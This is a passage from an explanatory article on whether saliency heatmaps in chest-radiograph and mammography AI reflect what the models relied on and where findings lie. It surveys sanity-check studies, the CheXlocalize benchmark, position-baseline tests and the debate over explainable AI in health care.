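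Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and the two animals almost zero. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM resists such tampering, but it also shows that a map can highlight an object when the network's score for that object is close to zero.

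Software can reduce the problem by using one fixed colour scale for all patients, or by showing maps only for flagged findings. Even then, the red part draws the reader's attention. In the original example, the two faint cells contribute 2 of the 6 units of evidence. Without them, the score would be 0, which corresponds to 50%. If the hospital's threshold is 55%, the radiologist gets a flag only because of the faint cells, but she is probably studying the bright one.

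### Other ways to compute a map

Integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel instead of to coarse cells. The method starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and turns it gradually into the actual radiograph. At each step it records how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The pixel's final value is its average sensitivity multiplied by the difference between its brightness in the radiograph and in the baseline:

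value of a pixel = (x − x₀) × (average gradient on the way from x₀ to x)

Here x is the pixel in the radiograph and x₀ is the same pixel in the baseline. The values add up to the change in score between the two images. If the baseline is black, multiplying by x − x₀ gives every black pixel a value of zero, however much the model relied on it. Air around a collapsed lung is nearly black on a radiograph, so its pixels can get values close to zero even if the model relied on them.

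Occlusion, the most direct method, covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls. This tests the model itself, but it takes many runs, and the result depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35. Occlusion can also mislead. If a patient has two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering one barely changes the score. A grey square in the middle of a lung is also unlike anything in the training images, so the model may react to the square itself.

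LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into irregular pieces of similar pixels, blanks out random combinations of them, and records the AI's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple model in which every piece adds a fixed amount to the score or subtracts one, and the map shows these amounts. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of the radiograph for each LIME map.

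SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It assigns each pixel the average difference it makes to the score across many combinations of the other pixels. The exact calculation would take far too long, so software estimates it from samples. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 ordinary radiographs to fill in for missing pixels and drew 100 samples for each map.

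Unlike all of these, a trained localizer learns from outlines drawn by radiologists. During training, its developer compares each outline it predicts with a radiologist's and adjusts the model where they differ. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* distinguishes saliency maps from models that learn to classify a disease and outline it together. A class activation map isn't corrected against radiologists' outlines, but it comes from the network that produced the score, whereas Annalise's overlay seems to come from elsewhere.

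### Does the map change when the model does?

A radiologist cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, so researchers test it by changing something and checking whether the map responds. In an early test, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, which means covering patches of an image and recording how the model's score changes. They did this for 2,510 photographs and measured how closely each method's map ranked the areas in the same order as the score changes did. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that traces the score back to individual pixels and ignores negative signals on the way. Grad-CAM did better than its rivals, but 0.254 is a weak match, and occlusion is an imperfect test of what a model relied on.

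In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network could only guess on new images, so a faithful method should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels. The researchers imagine the same test in medicine, with diagnoses randomly assigned to CT scans. If a method's maps stayed the same, they could not have explained the relation between scan and diagnosis.

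The tests covered a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get a sharper picture, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative values had no relation to the original, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

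The bird stays visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the product contains the picture even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to that output. On a chest film, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of any nodule, and a radiologist looking for a nodule might well think the result made sense.

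Judging heatmaps by eye can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation ignore what a network has learned, yet both did well in a study that relied on people's judgement. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had both given the correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The two networks had different structures, which can affect a map regardless of training, so the workers may have picked the better network by recognising the effect of its structure.

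Grad-CAM's pass also depends on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare the maps before and after randomization. On one, which compares the structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the methods that failed.

Later researchers disputed the test itself, because when an image shows one object on a plain background, even a random network's map will tend to follow the object. For *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they built images that contained two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object decided the answer, and they looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version, so the researchers saw no reason in these tests to prefer one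 over the other. They also note that the correct map is generally unknown.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original tests and got better results for several methods. Maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, changed when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

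These disputes matter less for class activation maps, which can hardly fail a randomization test. Each map is computed from the weights w_k, so replacing the weights with random numbers is bound to change it. Chapagai and colleagues did this with DenseNet-121 on 200 radiographs, and the average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03. For their vision transformer it was −0.13. They conclude, correctly, that the maps depend on what the models learned. But a map can depend on the model and still show the evidence in the wrong place, for instance because the cells are 4 cm wide.

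### Tests on medical images

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two sets of medical images, one with abnormalities outlined and the other with boxes around them. They tested how well the maps located the abnormalities and whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. They also tested whether the maps stayed similar after retraining the same kind of network (repeatability) and across different kinds of network (reproducibility). For comparison, they trained networks to locate the abnormalities in the same images.

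All eight methods failed at least one criterion and did worse than the localizers. Five failed the randomization test on the images with outlines, but only two failed it on the images with boxes. This fits the argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images as well as the method. Most of the methods were also less repeatable and less reproducible than the localizers. Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to locate a finding train a model to do that.

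That recommendation is well supported, but not every failure in this study is a failure of faithfulness. If a classifier relied on a metal marker in the corner of the image, a faithful map would highlight the marker and do badly on location. Two networks trained separately may rely on different parts of the image, and their maps should then differ. Only the randomization test directly tests whether a map reflects its model. Poor repeatability is still a problem for radiologists. If a company retrained its software, the scores could stay as accurate as before while the highlighted patches moved, and a radiologist would have no way to tell which version was closer to the truth.

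An earlier study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), set up similar tests on radiographs of patients with pneumonia, including one with randomized labels. Zhang and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. Chapagai and colleagues cite the work of Arun and Zhang as evidence that several methods fail tests of localization, robustness and repeatability. A method is robust if its map barely changes when the image changes in ways too small to matter.

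Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested heatmaps by reversing occlusion. They started from a fully blurred image, restored the pixels that a method had marked as important, and checked how quickly the classifier recovered its answer. If a map marks what the model relies on, restoring a few pixels should be enough. On brain scans and chest radiographs from a collection on COVID-19, two methods that highlight whole regions, ScoreCAM and XRAI, did best overall. But on one of the two measures, random masks sometimes did better than established methods. A random mask contains no information about the model, so when one does better than a method on an image, the test has not shown that the method's map is faithful for that image.

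*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested heatmaps on both how closely they matched radiologists' boxes and how well they showed what the classifier relied on. Qiu combined a class activation map with a second map, made by a network that had never learned any disease labels, that shows how unusual each patch of the film is compared with the same place in 1,000 other radiographs. In an exploratory analysis, the combined map fitted radiologists' boxes better than the class activation map alone or Grad-CAM, although the advantage depended on how Qiu turned the maps into boxes. But when Qiu covered patches of the radiographs and recorded the effect on the classifier's score, the combined map matched those effects worst of the three.

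The second map isn't used to produce the score, so adding it can move the colour towards the disease and away from what the classifier relied on. A company could do this in good faith to improve its heatmaps. Radiologists would then see patches in more sensible places, but the patches would be poorer evidence of how the software reached its score.

Some evidence favours Grad-CAM. Qiu describes another study that used the covering test on models trained with both images and text. On six of its seven tests, the models' maps ran opposite to the effect of covering. But the researchers used Grad-CAM on two ordinary convolutional networks as positive controls, which were expected to pass, so their criticism does not extend to Grad-CAM. Qiu asked what happens when a second map is mixed in.

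For convolutional networks that average their feature maps and weight the averages, there is a fairly good case that Grad-CAM shows roughly which large area raised the score. The case is weaker for fine detail and for other kinds of network. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warns that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP can be unstable, that their results can change with how the image was prepared, and that they may highlight regions that are only correlated with a label.

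### Finding a fault across many images

Heatmaps have their best record as a tool for developers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They retrained the network on the same number of pictures, with more male nurses and female doctors. It then got 90% right, and the maps highlighted things like the white coat and the stethoscope.

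The same kind of fault affects chest radiograph models. A shortcut is a feature that tends to appear with the disease in the training images but isn't part of it. For example, a hospital that treats sicker patients may use its own style of marker on its films, and a model can raise its pneumonia score when that marker is present. Zech and colleagues studied a pneumonia model in 2018, and DeGrave and colleagues studied AI for detecting COVID-19 in 2021. In such work, developers used heatmaps to find that models had picked up hospital markers and other shortcuts. These findings were valuable because a model that relies on a marker can look excellent at the hospitals where it was trained and fail elsewhere.

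Looking at many images works because errors in single maps matter less. Suppose a developer collects the heatmaps for 500 nodule flags, and 100 of them peak on the corner marker. The marker covers perhaps 1% of the film, so if the peaks fell at random, only about 5 would land there. Even if many of the 500 maps are inaccurate, the difference is hard to explain unless the model responds to the marker. The heatmaps only have to suggest this possibility, which the developer can then test by cropping out the markers and running the model again, or by training a new model, as Selvaraju and colleagues did.

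Heatmaps can also fail to reveal shortcuts. A model might respond to the overall contrast of films from one X-ray machine, which has no particular location. A shortcut might also be in a sensible place. For example, a model might learn to detect air around the lung from the drain that doctors insert to remove the air. The map would highlight the correct side of the chest, and a developer could look through hundreds of such maps without suspecting a problem. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work for a similar point, that a plausible map need not reveal why a model does badly at a new hospital.

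In their own study, they measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, adjusting for how much of the image the chest filled. When they ran DenseNet-121 on X-rays from Stanford instead of from the American hospital where it was trained, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare. A hospital could notice such a change by monitoring its maps over some months. The vision transformer's maps, taken across all flags together, became more concentrated on the chest at Stanford. A hospital can therefore infer from a shift across many maps that something about its images or patients differs, but not whether the software has become less reliable.

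The radiologist in the invented case has only one film and one patch, so she can't tell whether the patch belongs to a pattern. She can crop the film and run the model again only if the software allows it. Even if the patch lies on the density by the first rib, the marker on the film may have contributed to the score through a heatmap cell too faint for her to notice.

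## Do heatmaps point to the disease?

The orange patch can help the radiologist in the invented case, even if she knows nothing about the model, as long as patches like it usually lie on the abnormality. Researchers can test this without knowing what the model relied on. They ask radiologists to outline a finding on many images and compare the outlines with the heatmaps.

### Two ways to score a heatmap

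Most researchers use one of two scores for this comparison. One is intersection over union (IoU), which Lunit used in its test. It is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. A heatmap has no outline, so the researcher first picks a cut-off and keeps the part of the map above it. The other score is the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

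The two scores can disagree about the same image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The first is a film with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The heatmap and the radiologists' outline had an IoU of only 0.078, but the map's highest point lay in the fluid, so the film counts as a hit. The second is a film with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest), where the outline under test came from a second group of radiologists rather than a heatmap. It matched the reference well, with an IoU of 0.682, but the single point chosen to represent the finding lay just outside the reference, so the film counts as a miss.

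The hit rate is more relevant than IoU for a radiologist who uses a patch only to decide where to look. The effusion map would have led her to the fluid. But an IoU of 0.078 could mean that the patch covered all of the fluid and was 13 times as large, or that it covered only a thirteenth of the fluid and nothing else. She would find the small patch much more helpful.

Both scores also depend on the size of the finding. The nodule in the invented case is about 1 cm across, with an area of about 0.8 cm². If the heatmap highlights a single cell 4 cm square, centred on the nodule, the IoU is only 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05. The hit rate favours large findings because a point chosen at random is more likely to land on them. If an enlarged heart covers a fifth of the film, a random point hits it one time in five. On a film 40 cm square, a random point would hit the nodule about once in 2,000 tries.

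### Heatmaps against radiologists

For their benchmark, CheXlocalize, Saporta and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford that has a label for each finding but no locations. They trained 30 copies for each combination of network (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 or Inception-v4) and saliency method, and pooled the results.

They tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which are described above. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently, and Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern from those maps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation trace the score back through the network to the pixels. The researchers tried Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three networks, and the other four only on DenseNet-121.

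The ten findings were partial lung collapse (atelectasis), an enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs (oedema), an enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung lesions, lung opacity, pleural effusion, air around the lung (pneumothorax) and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave a human benchmark. The benchmark is sensible because radiologists don't agree exactly on where a hazy patch ends, and it would be unfair to expect a heatmap to match the reference outlines better than other radiologists do. The three also knew from the labels which findings were on each film, so they only had to locate them.

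The researchers scored heatmaps only on true positives, meaning films where the finding was present and the classifier had flagged it. That way, a map did not lose points because the classifier had missed the finding. The results therefore apply to a radiologist looking at a correct flag.

Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 did best overall, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists. In their 2022 journal paper, its heatmaps were on average 24.0% worse than the human benchmark on IoU and 29.4% worse on hit rate. (The IoU figure was 26.6% in an earlier preprint.) These percentages are relative, so if the radiologists' points hit a finding on 80 films out of 100, heatmaps that were 29.4% worse would hit it on about 56.

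Heatmaps did worst on lung lesions, the group that includes nodules. In the preprint, Grad-CAM was 76.2% worse than the radiologists on IoU for these lesions and 65.9% worse on hit rate. The uncertainty range for the hit rate figure is wide, from 35.3% to 91.7%, but even the low end is a large gap.

The classifier's AUC for support devices was 0.969, one of its highest scores, so it could nearly always tell a film with a device from one without. Yet the hit rate in the preprint was 0.357, so the heatmap's highest point was off the device in about two-thirds of the films it correctly flagged. A company therefore can't use a high AUC as evidence that its heatmaps mark the right place.

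Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method caused the maps to miss. The model might recognise devices partly from something else in the image, since patients with tubes and lines are often too ill to stand and have their radiographs taken in bed. A map that accurately showed what the model used would then highlight the wrong place. Equally, the model might have relied on the tube and the map might have failed to show this.

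### Where heatmaps did better

Grad-CAM scored significantly higher than the human benchmark on IoU for atelectasis and consolidation. Its advantage for consolidation was 56.1%, according to the preprint. It would be remarkable if this meant that a classifier trained without outlines could locate consolidation better than three radiologists.

Qiu, who reused the same outlines, gives a more likely explanation, which is that the three radiologists drew tighter outlines than the two who made the reference. Their outlines were larger than the reference in only 14.7% of cases, and their median area was 68% of the reference area. An outline that lies entirely inside the reference and covers 68% of it can't have an IoU above 0.68. Consolidation and atelectasis often have vague edges, so a large, diffuse patch on a heatmap may match a generous outline better than a tight outline does. The hit rate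 doesn't depend on how generously anyone draws, and on that measure Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists for any finding.

The best method also changed with the finding. For pneumothorax, integrated gradients had a hit rate of 0.801 and Grad-CAM only 0.392. This is surprising, because integrated gradients gives values near zero to nearly black areas such as the air around the lung. But a hit needs only one pixel in the right place, and the highest value could lie on a rib that crosses the air or on the thin white line at the edge of the collapsed lung. A company that chose Grad-CAM because it had the best average would give radiologists worse maps for pneumothorax, which can need urgent treatment.

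Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. This seems natural, since an obvious effusion produces strong evidence in one place. It also means the map is least reliable for faint findings, where the radiologist would most like help. If the same holds for nodules, a patch with a score of 95% is more likely to be in the right place than the one in the invented case, but the radiologist is also less likely to need it.

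Pooling 30 networks probably made the maps look better than a hospital could expect from a single network. When the researchers used only the best single network for each finding, IoU fell for all ten findings and the hit rate fell for six.

### Size, number and shape

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the film. Grad-CAM's coarse grid explains much of this, because a highlighted cell over a small nodule covers mostly normal lung.

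Long, thin findings have the same problem even when they are not small. A tube 3 mm wide that runs 20 cm down the chest has an area of 6 cm². Even if the heatmap follows it perfectly with a strip of 4 cm cells, the strip covers 80 cm², so the IoU is 6 ÷ 80 = 0.075. The highest point of the map is also likely to miss the tube, because the tube fills so little of the cell.

When a finding appears in several places, the cut-off can remove some of them from the map. If a patient has a large effusion on the left and a small one on the right, the map's highest value will probably be on the left. If the researcher keeps only the parts above half of that value, the right side may disappear. The map still scores a hit because its highest point is in fluid, but the IoU falls.

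An enlarged heart has none of these disadvantages, because it is large, single and simple in outline. It is also nearly always in the same place, which makes it less clear what a good score means.

### Guessing the usual position

A heatmap that always highlighted the lower middle of the chest would score well at locating enlarged hearts, even though it didn't depend on the particular radiograph. Researchers who test networks on ordinary photographs often check for this, but Qiu knew of no earlier study that had done so for chest radiographs.

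Qiu used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on 880 films, covering eight findings, and converted each heatmap into a box. A map succeeded if its box and the radiologist's had an IoU of at least 0.1, which is a lenient test. Qiu then compared each map's box with copies that were shifted, placed at random, or centred on the film. For each finding, the map had to do better than the best-performing type of copy. Since the copies were the same size as the original box, any advantage had to come from position.

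With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM succeeded on 53% of boxes, averaged over the eight findings, and the moved boxes succeeded on 36%. For class activation maps, the figures were 48% and 37%. So a box of the right size, placed without regard to the film, could score about two thirds as high as Grad-CAM and three quarters as high as class activation maps.

For an enlarged heart, a moved box could succeed every time on a related measure, the share of the map's box that the radiologist's box covers, so Qiu excluded that finding. The two kinds of map reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. For pneumonia, class activation maps from DenseNet-121 did not reliably beat them by either measure.

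Qiu repeated the test on the CheXlocalize outlines, converted to 2,744 boxes on 584 films. On the related measure, Grad-CAM's boxes succeeded on 59.8% of these, and copies of its boxes moved to other positions succeeded on 60.6%. The difference is within the variation between training runs, so on average Grad-CAM's boxes were no better placed than the moved copies.

Qiu also gave the test to people, to check that it could be passed. The outlines by Saporta's three radiologists beat their own moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested. By IoU, they passed on seven of eight findings when the two-radiologist outlines were the reference. When Qiu swapped the groups, so that the three supplied the reference, the result dropped to four of eight. The results vary partly because one group drew more tightly than the other. Qiu had to leave out the few findings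 that only one group had marked, which made the test somewhat easier for people than for the maps.

A heatmap's high score on a finding with a fixed position is of little use to a radiologist, because she already knows where the heart is and that fluid collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands. A highlight in those places is informative only if the heatmap would have highlighted somewhere else, or nothing, on a different X-ray.

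Nodules are the opposite case because they can appear anywhere in the lungs. Grad-CAM's boxes passed the lenient test for only 13% of them. But depending on the training run, Grad-CAM found seven to ten nodules that the moved boxes missed, and the moved boxes never found one that Grad-CAM missed, so the maps did contain some information about where the nodules were. In the invented case, an orange patch on a nodule would therefore be hard to explain as a lucky guess, but Grad-CAM seldom produces a patch that fits a nodule even loosely.

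### How the scoring rules change the result

Qiu also measured how much a score depends on how a researcher turns a map into a box. Researchers usually keep everything above half of the map's range and draw a box round the largest connected piece. Qiu tried other cut-offs on the same maps and the same 984 boxes. The figures below pool all the boxes, so they differ slightly from the averages over findings.

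| Map | Cut-off | Typical size of its box, relative to the radiologist's | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.50 | 5.9 times | 52.7% | 14.1% |
| Class activation map | 0.70 | 2.1 times | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.8 times | 56.9% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 1.8 times | 58.1% | 7.3% |

Raising the cut-off increased the class activation map's score on the lenient test and halved its score on the strict one, though the map had not changed. At a cut-off of 0.50, Grad-CAM is ahead by about four percentage points on the lenient test. With the best cut-off in the table for each map, the class activation map is slightly ahead.

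The rule for drawing the box can matter even more. Qiu also tried drawing it round the piece that contains the map's highest point, instead of the largest piece, and drawing one box round all the pieces. For class activation maps and Grad-CAM, the share that passed the lenient test changed by about two percentage points at most. But the share for Qiu's own map, which combines a class activation map with a map of how unusual each part of the film is, fell from 63.6% to 42.0% with the highest-point rule and to 44.0% with the single box. Qiu's map did better than both other methods with the largest-piece rule, but worse than both with either alternative.

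Qiu attributes this to the map breaking up into separate patches. Across 13 kinds of map, the more scattered the highlighted areas were, the more the score depended on the rule. The brightest spot on the combined map was also often in a different patch from the finding, so a radiologist who looked there would be looking in the wrong place, even though the map scored well under the usual rule.

Published figures for how well heatmaps overlap with disease are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same cut-off and the same rule. The CheXlocalize results are fairly safe from this problem because Saporta and colleagues got similar results with two ways of choosing the cut-off, and the hit rate doesn't use one.

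Qiu's study also has weaknesses. It is a preprint by a single author, and the radiologist who drew each box had already seen the name of the finding. The collection has no separate set of boxes for making design choices, so Qiu developed the combined map on the same boxes used to score it. This is a reason to doubt the combined map's advantage, which did not fully carry over to CheXlocalize. It matters less for the tests of Grad-CAM and class activation maps, because Qiu didn't design those methods.

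### Overlap and what the model relied on

A good overlap score doesn't show that a map is faithful. The table shows the results of Qiu's covering test, described earlier, next to the overlap scores for the same maps.

| Map (DenseNet-121) | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of covering |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu's combined map | 63.6% | 0.154 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| Class activation map | 52.7% | 0.223 |

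The two tests ranked the maps in opposite orders, so the map that overlapped best with radiologists' boxes corresponded least to what changed the classifier's score. Qiu accepts this and recommends the class activation map to readers who want to know why the model made its prediction, and the combined map to those who want to find the abnormality.

The combined map was also the least faithful on the two other networks and on CheXpert films. Overlap was less consistent. On CheXlocalize, with the same settings, the class activation map had both the best overlap and the best correlation. None of the correlations is high, and they are close to the 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues got for Grad-CAM on photographs.

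### Heatmaps on mammograms

Researchers have found similar problems in breast imaging, where the abnormalities are often smaller. For *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (2024), Cerekci, Alis and colleagues trained a classifier on mammograms from 2,244 women to tell whether a breast had cancer, without teaching it where the cancers were. They tested it on mammograms from another 748 women. Three breast radiologists worked together to draw boxes round the cancers, using the pathology reports.

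The classifier was 80% accurate and found 69% of the cancers. The hit rate, which is how often the brightest part of the heatmap fell inside the box, was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, with a margin of 15 pixels around each box on images shrunk to 512 × 512. Grad-CAM's hit rate was still 0.41 when the researchers counted only the cancers that the classifier had correctly identified, so even then the brightest part of its heatmap was outside the box about six times in ten.

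Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three networks on 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. Dense breasts have more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. The highest point on the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of the others. A random point would have hit slightly more often in the dense breasts, so chance hits don't explain the gap.

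Much of the difference came from the type of cancer. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks of calcium, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. They scored about 3.5 times lower than solid masses on a measure of how strongly the maps favoured the lesion over the rest of the breast. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type and other differences between the groups, Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but this gap was no longer significant once Jaheen corrected for running multiple statistical tests.

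Jaheen also examined whether the model or the saliency method is at fault, a question Saporta and colleagues had to leave open. For each view, Jaheen replaced the lesion with a patch filled in from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the classifier's score fell, compared with replacing a patch elsewhere in the breast. The drop was smaller for dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the lesion in those images. The classifier therefore causes at least part of the heatmaps' poorer localization in dense breasts, and a better saliency method would not fix that part. The mammograms were scans of old film, so the exact figures may not apply to modern digital images.

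Some models trained for the task do considerably better. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two, GMIC and GLAM, that produce a saliency map as a step in reaching their answer. GMIC first makes a coarse map of the whole breast, then passes the patches with the highest values to a second network to examine more closely. It also works on images of 2,944 × 1,920 pixels, so fine calcifications are more likely to stay visible than in the shrunken images that Cerekci and colleagues used.

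After Jiang and colleagues retrained the models on Australian mammograms, GMIC located 89.7% of the lesions and GLAM 86.5%, up from a little above 70% for both. These percentages are not hit rates as Cerekci and colleagues used the term, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The improvement also shows how much a model's ability to locate lesions can depend on whether it was trained on images from the same screening programme and machines.

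The same study shows that the reference is uncertain. Two radiologists with over 20 years' experience independently drew boxes on 856 mammograms, knowing that each contained cancer and with the pathology reports to hand. They disagreed about where the lesion was in 54 cases. GMIC's location matched at least one radiologist's in 47 of these and GLAM's in 45, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that AI could help settle such disagreements. But matching either of two people who point to different places is an easy test, and it doesn't show which radiologist was right. The models also detected a smaller share of cancers when the radiologists' boxes matched less well. GMIC detected 95.5% of the cancers with the closest match and 90.8% of those with the poorest.

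### From research classifiers to products

The low scores in the chest studies, and in those by Cerekci and Jaheen, come from research classifiers that learned from labels alone. Arun and colleagues found that trained localizers did better than all eight saliency methods they compared. Annalise's purple overlay seems to come from a network trained on outlines, so the 29.4% gap in CheXlocalize does not estimate how often that overlay misses. Lunit's own test of its mammography software also gave much better location results than Cerekci and colleagues got from their classifier.

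The figures matter more when a product's maker doesn't disclose how it produces its heatmaps. A saliency map from an ordinary classifier is likely to be much less reliable for a small nodule than for a large effusion, and a radiologist can't infer its reliability from the product's AUC. If the heatmap comes from a trained localizer, she needs that product's own results on how accurately it locates each finding.

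Training on outlines doesn't remove the problem of position, either. A localizer that drew a box round the heart on every film would overlap well with radiologists' boxes for enlarged hearts. To run Qiu's check on any product that draws boxes, a hospital with outlined films would only need to move each box and score it again.

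## Does a heatmap in the right place mean the finding is right?

Most tests of where heatmaps point use films on which the finding is present. A radiologist looking at a flagged film doesn't know whether the finding is there. The orange patch in the invented case lies on a round density in the lung, which makes sense whether the density is a nodule or the end of a rib. The patch's position would still be evidence that the flag is correct if false flags usually came with patches in odd places.

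### The reader supplies the reason

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against relying on highlighted patches. They accept that explanations can help people judge how a model behaves in general, but object to relying on them for individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why, so the reader assumes the reason she hopes the model had. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, users too often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case before them, so they rely on unwarranted intuition.

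*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* shows how this happens with a skin lesion. Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, and highlights the lower left of the lesion. If the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, he will assume the AI relied on it, although he knows only which area mattered. If he finds nothing suspicious, he can't tell what the AI responded to. If the area contains both a suspicious feature and a surgeon's pen mark, he can't tell which one led to the diagnosis. The researchers call this the interpretability gap and connect it with confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs.

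In the chest case, a radiologist who already leans towards a nodule will take the heatmap as support for her reading of the round density. A colleague who leans towards rib could look at the same patch and conclude that the AI mistook the rib for a nodule. The patch fits both opinions, so it shouldn't sway either radiologist more than the flag alone did.

Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar case the same year, writing that explanations computed after the fact give users a false impression of understanding the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

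### Replies in defence of explanations

Cinà and colleagues respond to seven criticisms of explainable AI, and they largely concede this one for images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so if a heatmap highlights an area where a doctor recognises a kidney, she can't know whether the AI also recognised a kidney or responded to something else. They defend explanations for other kinds of data, such as health records, where each entry means something by itself. If an explanation picks out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. That is a good reply for health records, but it doesn't answer the criticism for radiology.

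They also argue that misuse is no reason to give up a tool. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, but Cinà and colleagues recommend training users properly rather than abandoning p-values. The comparison doesn't quite work for heatmaps. Training can teach researchers to use p-values correctly, but a radiologist who learns that a patch doesn't show the model's reason still doesn't know the reason.

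They also reply that doctors already weigh uncertain and conflicting evidence, such as a CT scan that suggests infection and a blood test that doesn't, and that an explanation could be one more item to weigh. But the scan and the blood test are separate measurements, whereas a class activation map only shows the evidence already in the score in another form.

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations matter at all if the AI has passed proper tests. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose workings nobody can explain, because trials have shown that they help. The paper argues that explanations are useful to developers and for monitoring, but that rigorous validation serves users better. *Explainable AI* (2024) replies that explanations were never meant to replace validation and that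 trust needs both. Cinà and colleagues also call this a false choice. They add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary patients, and that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

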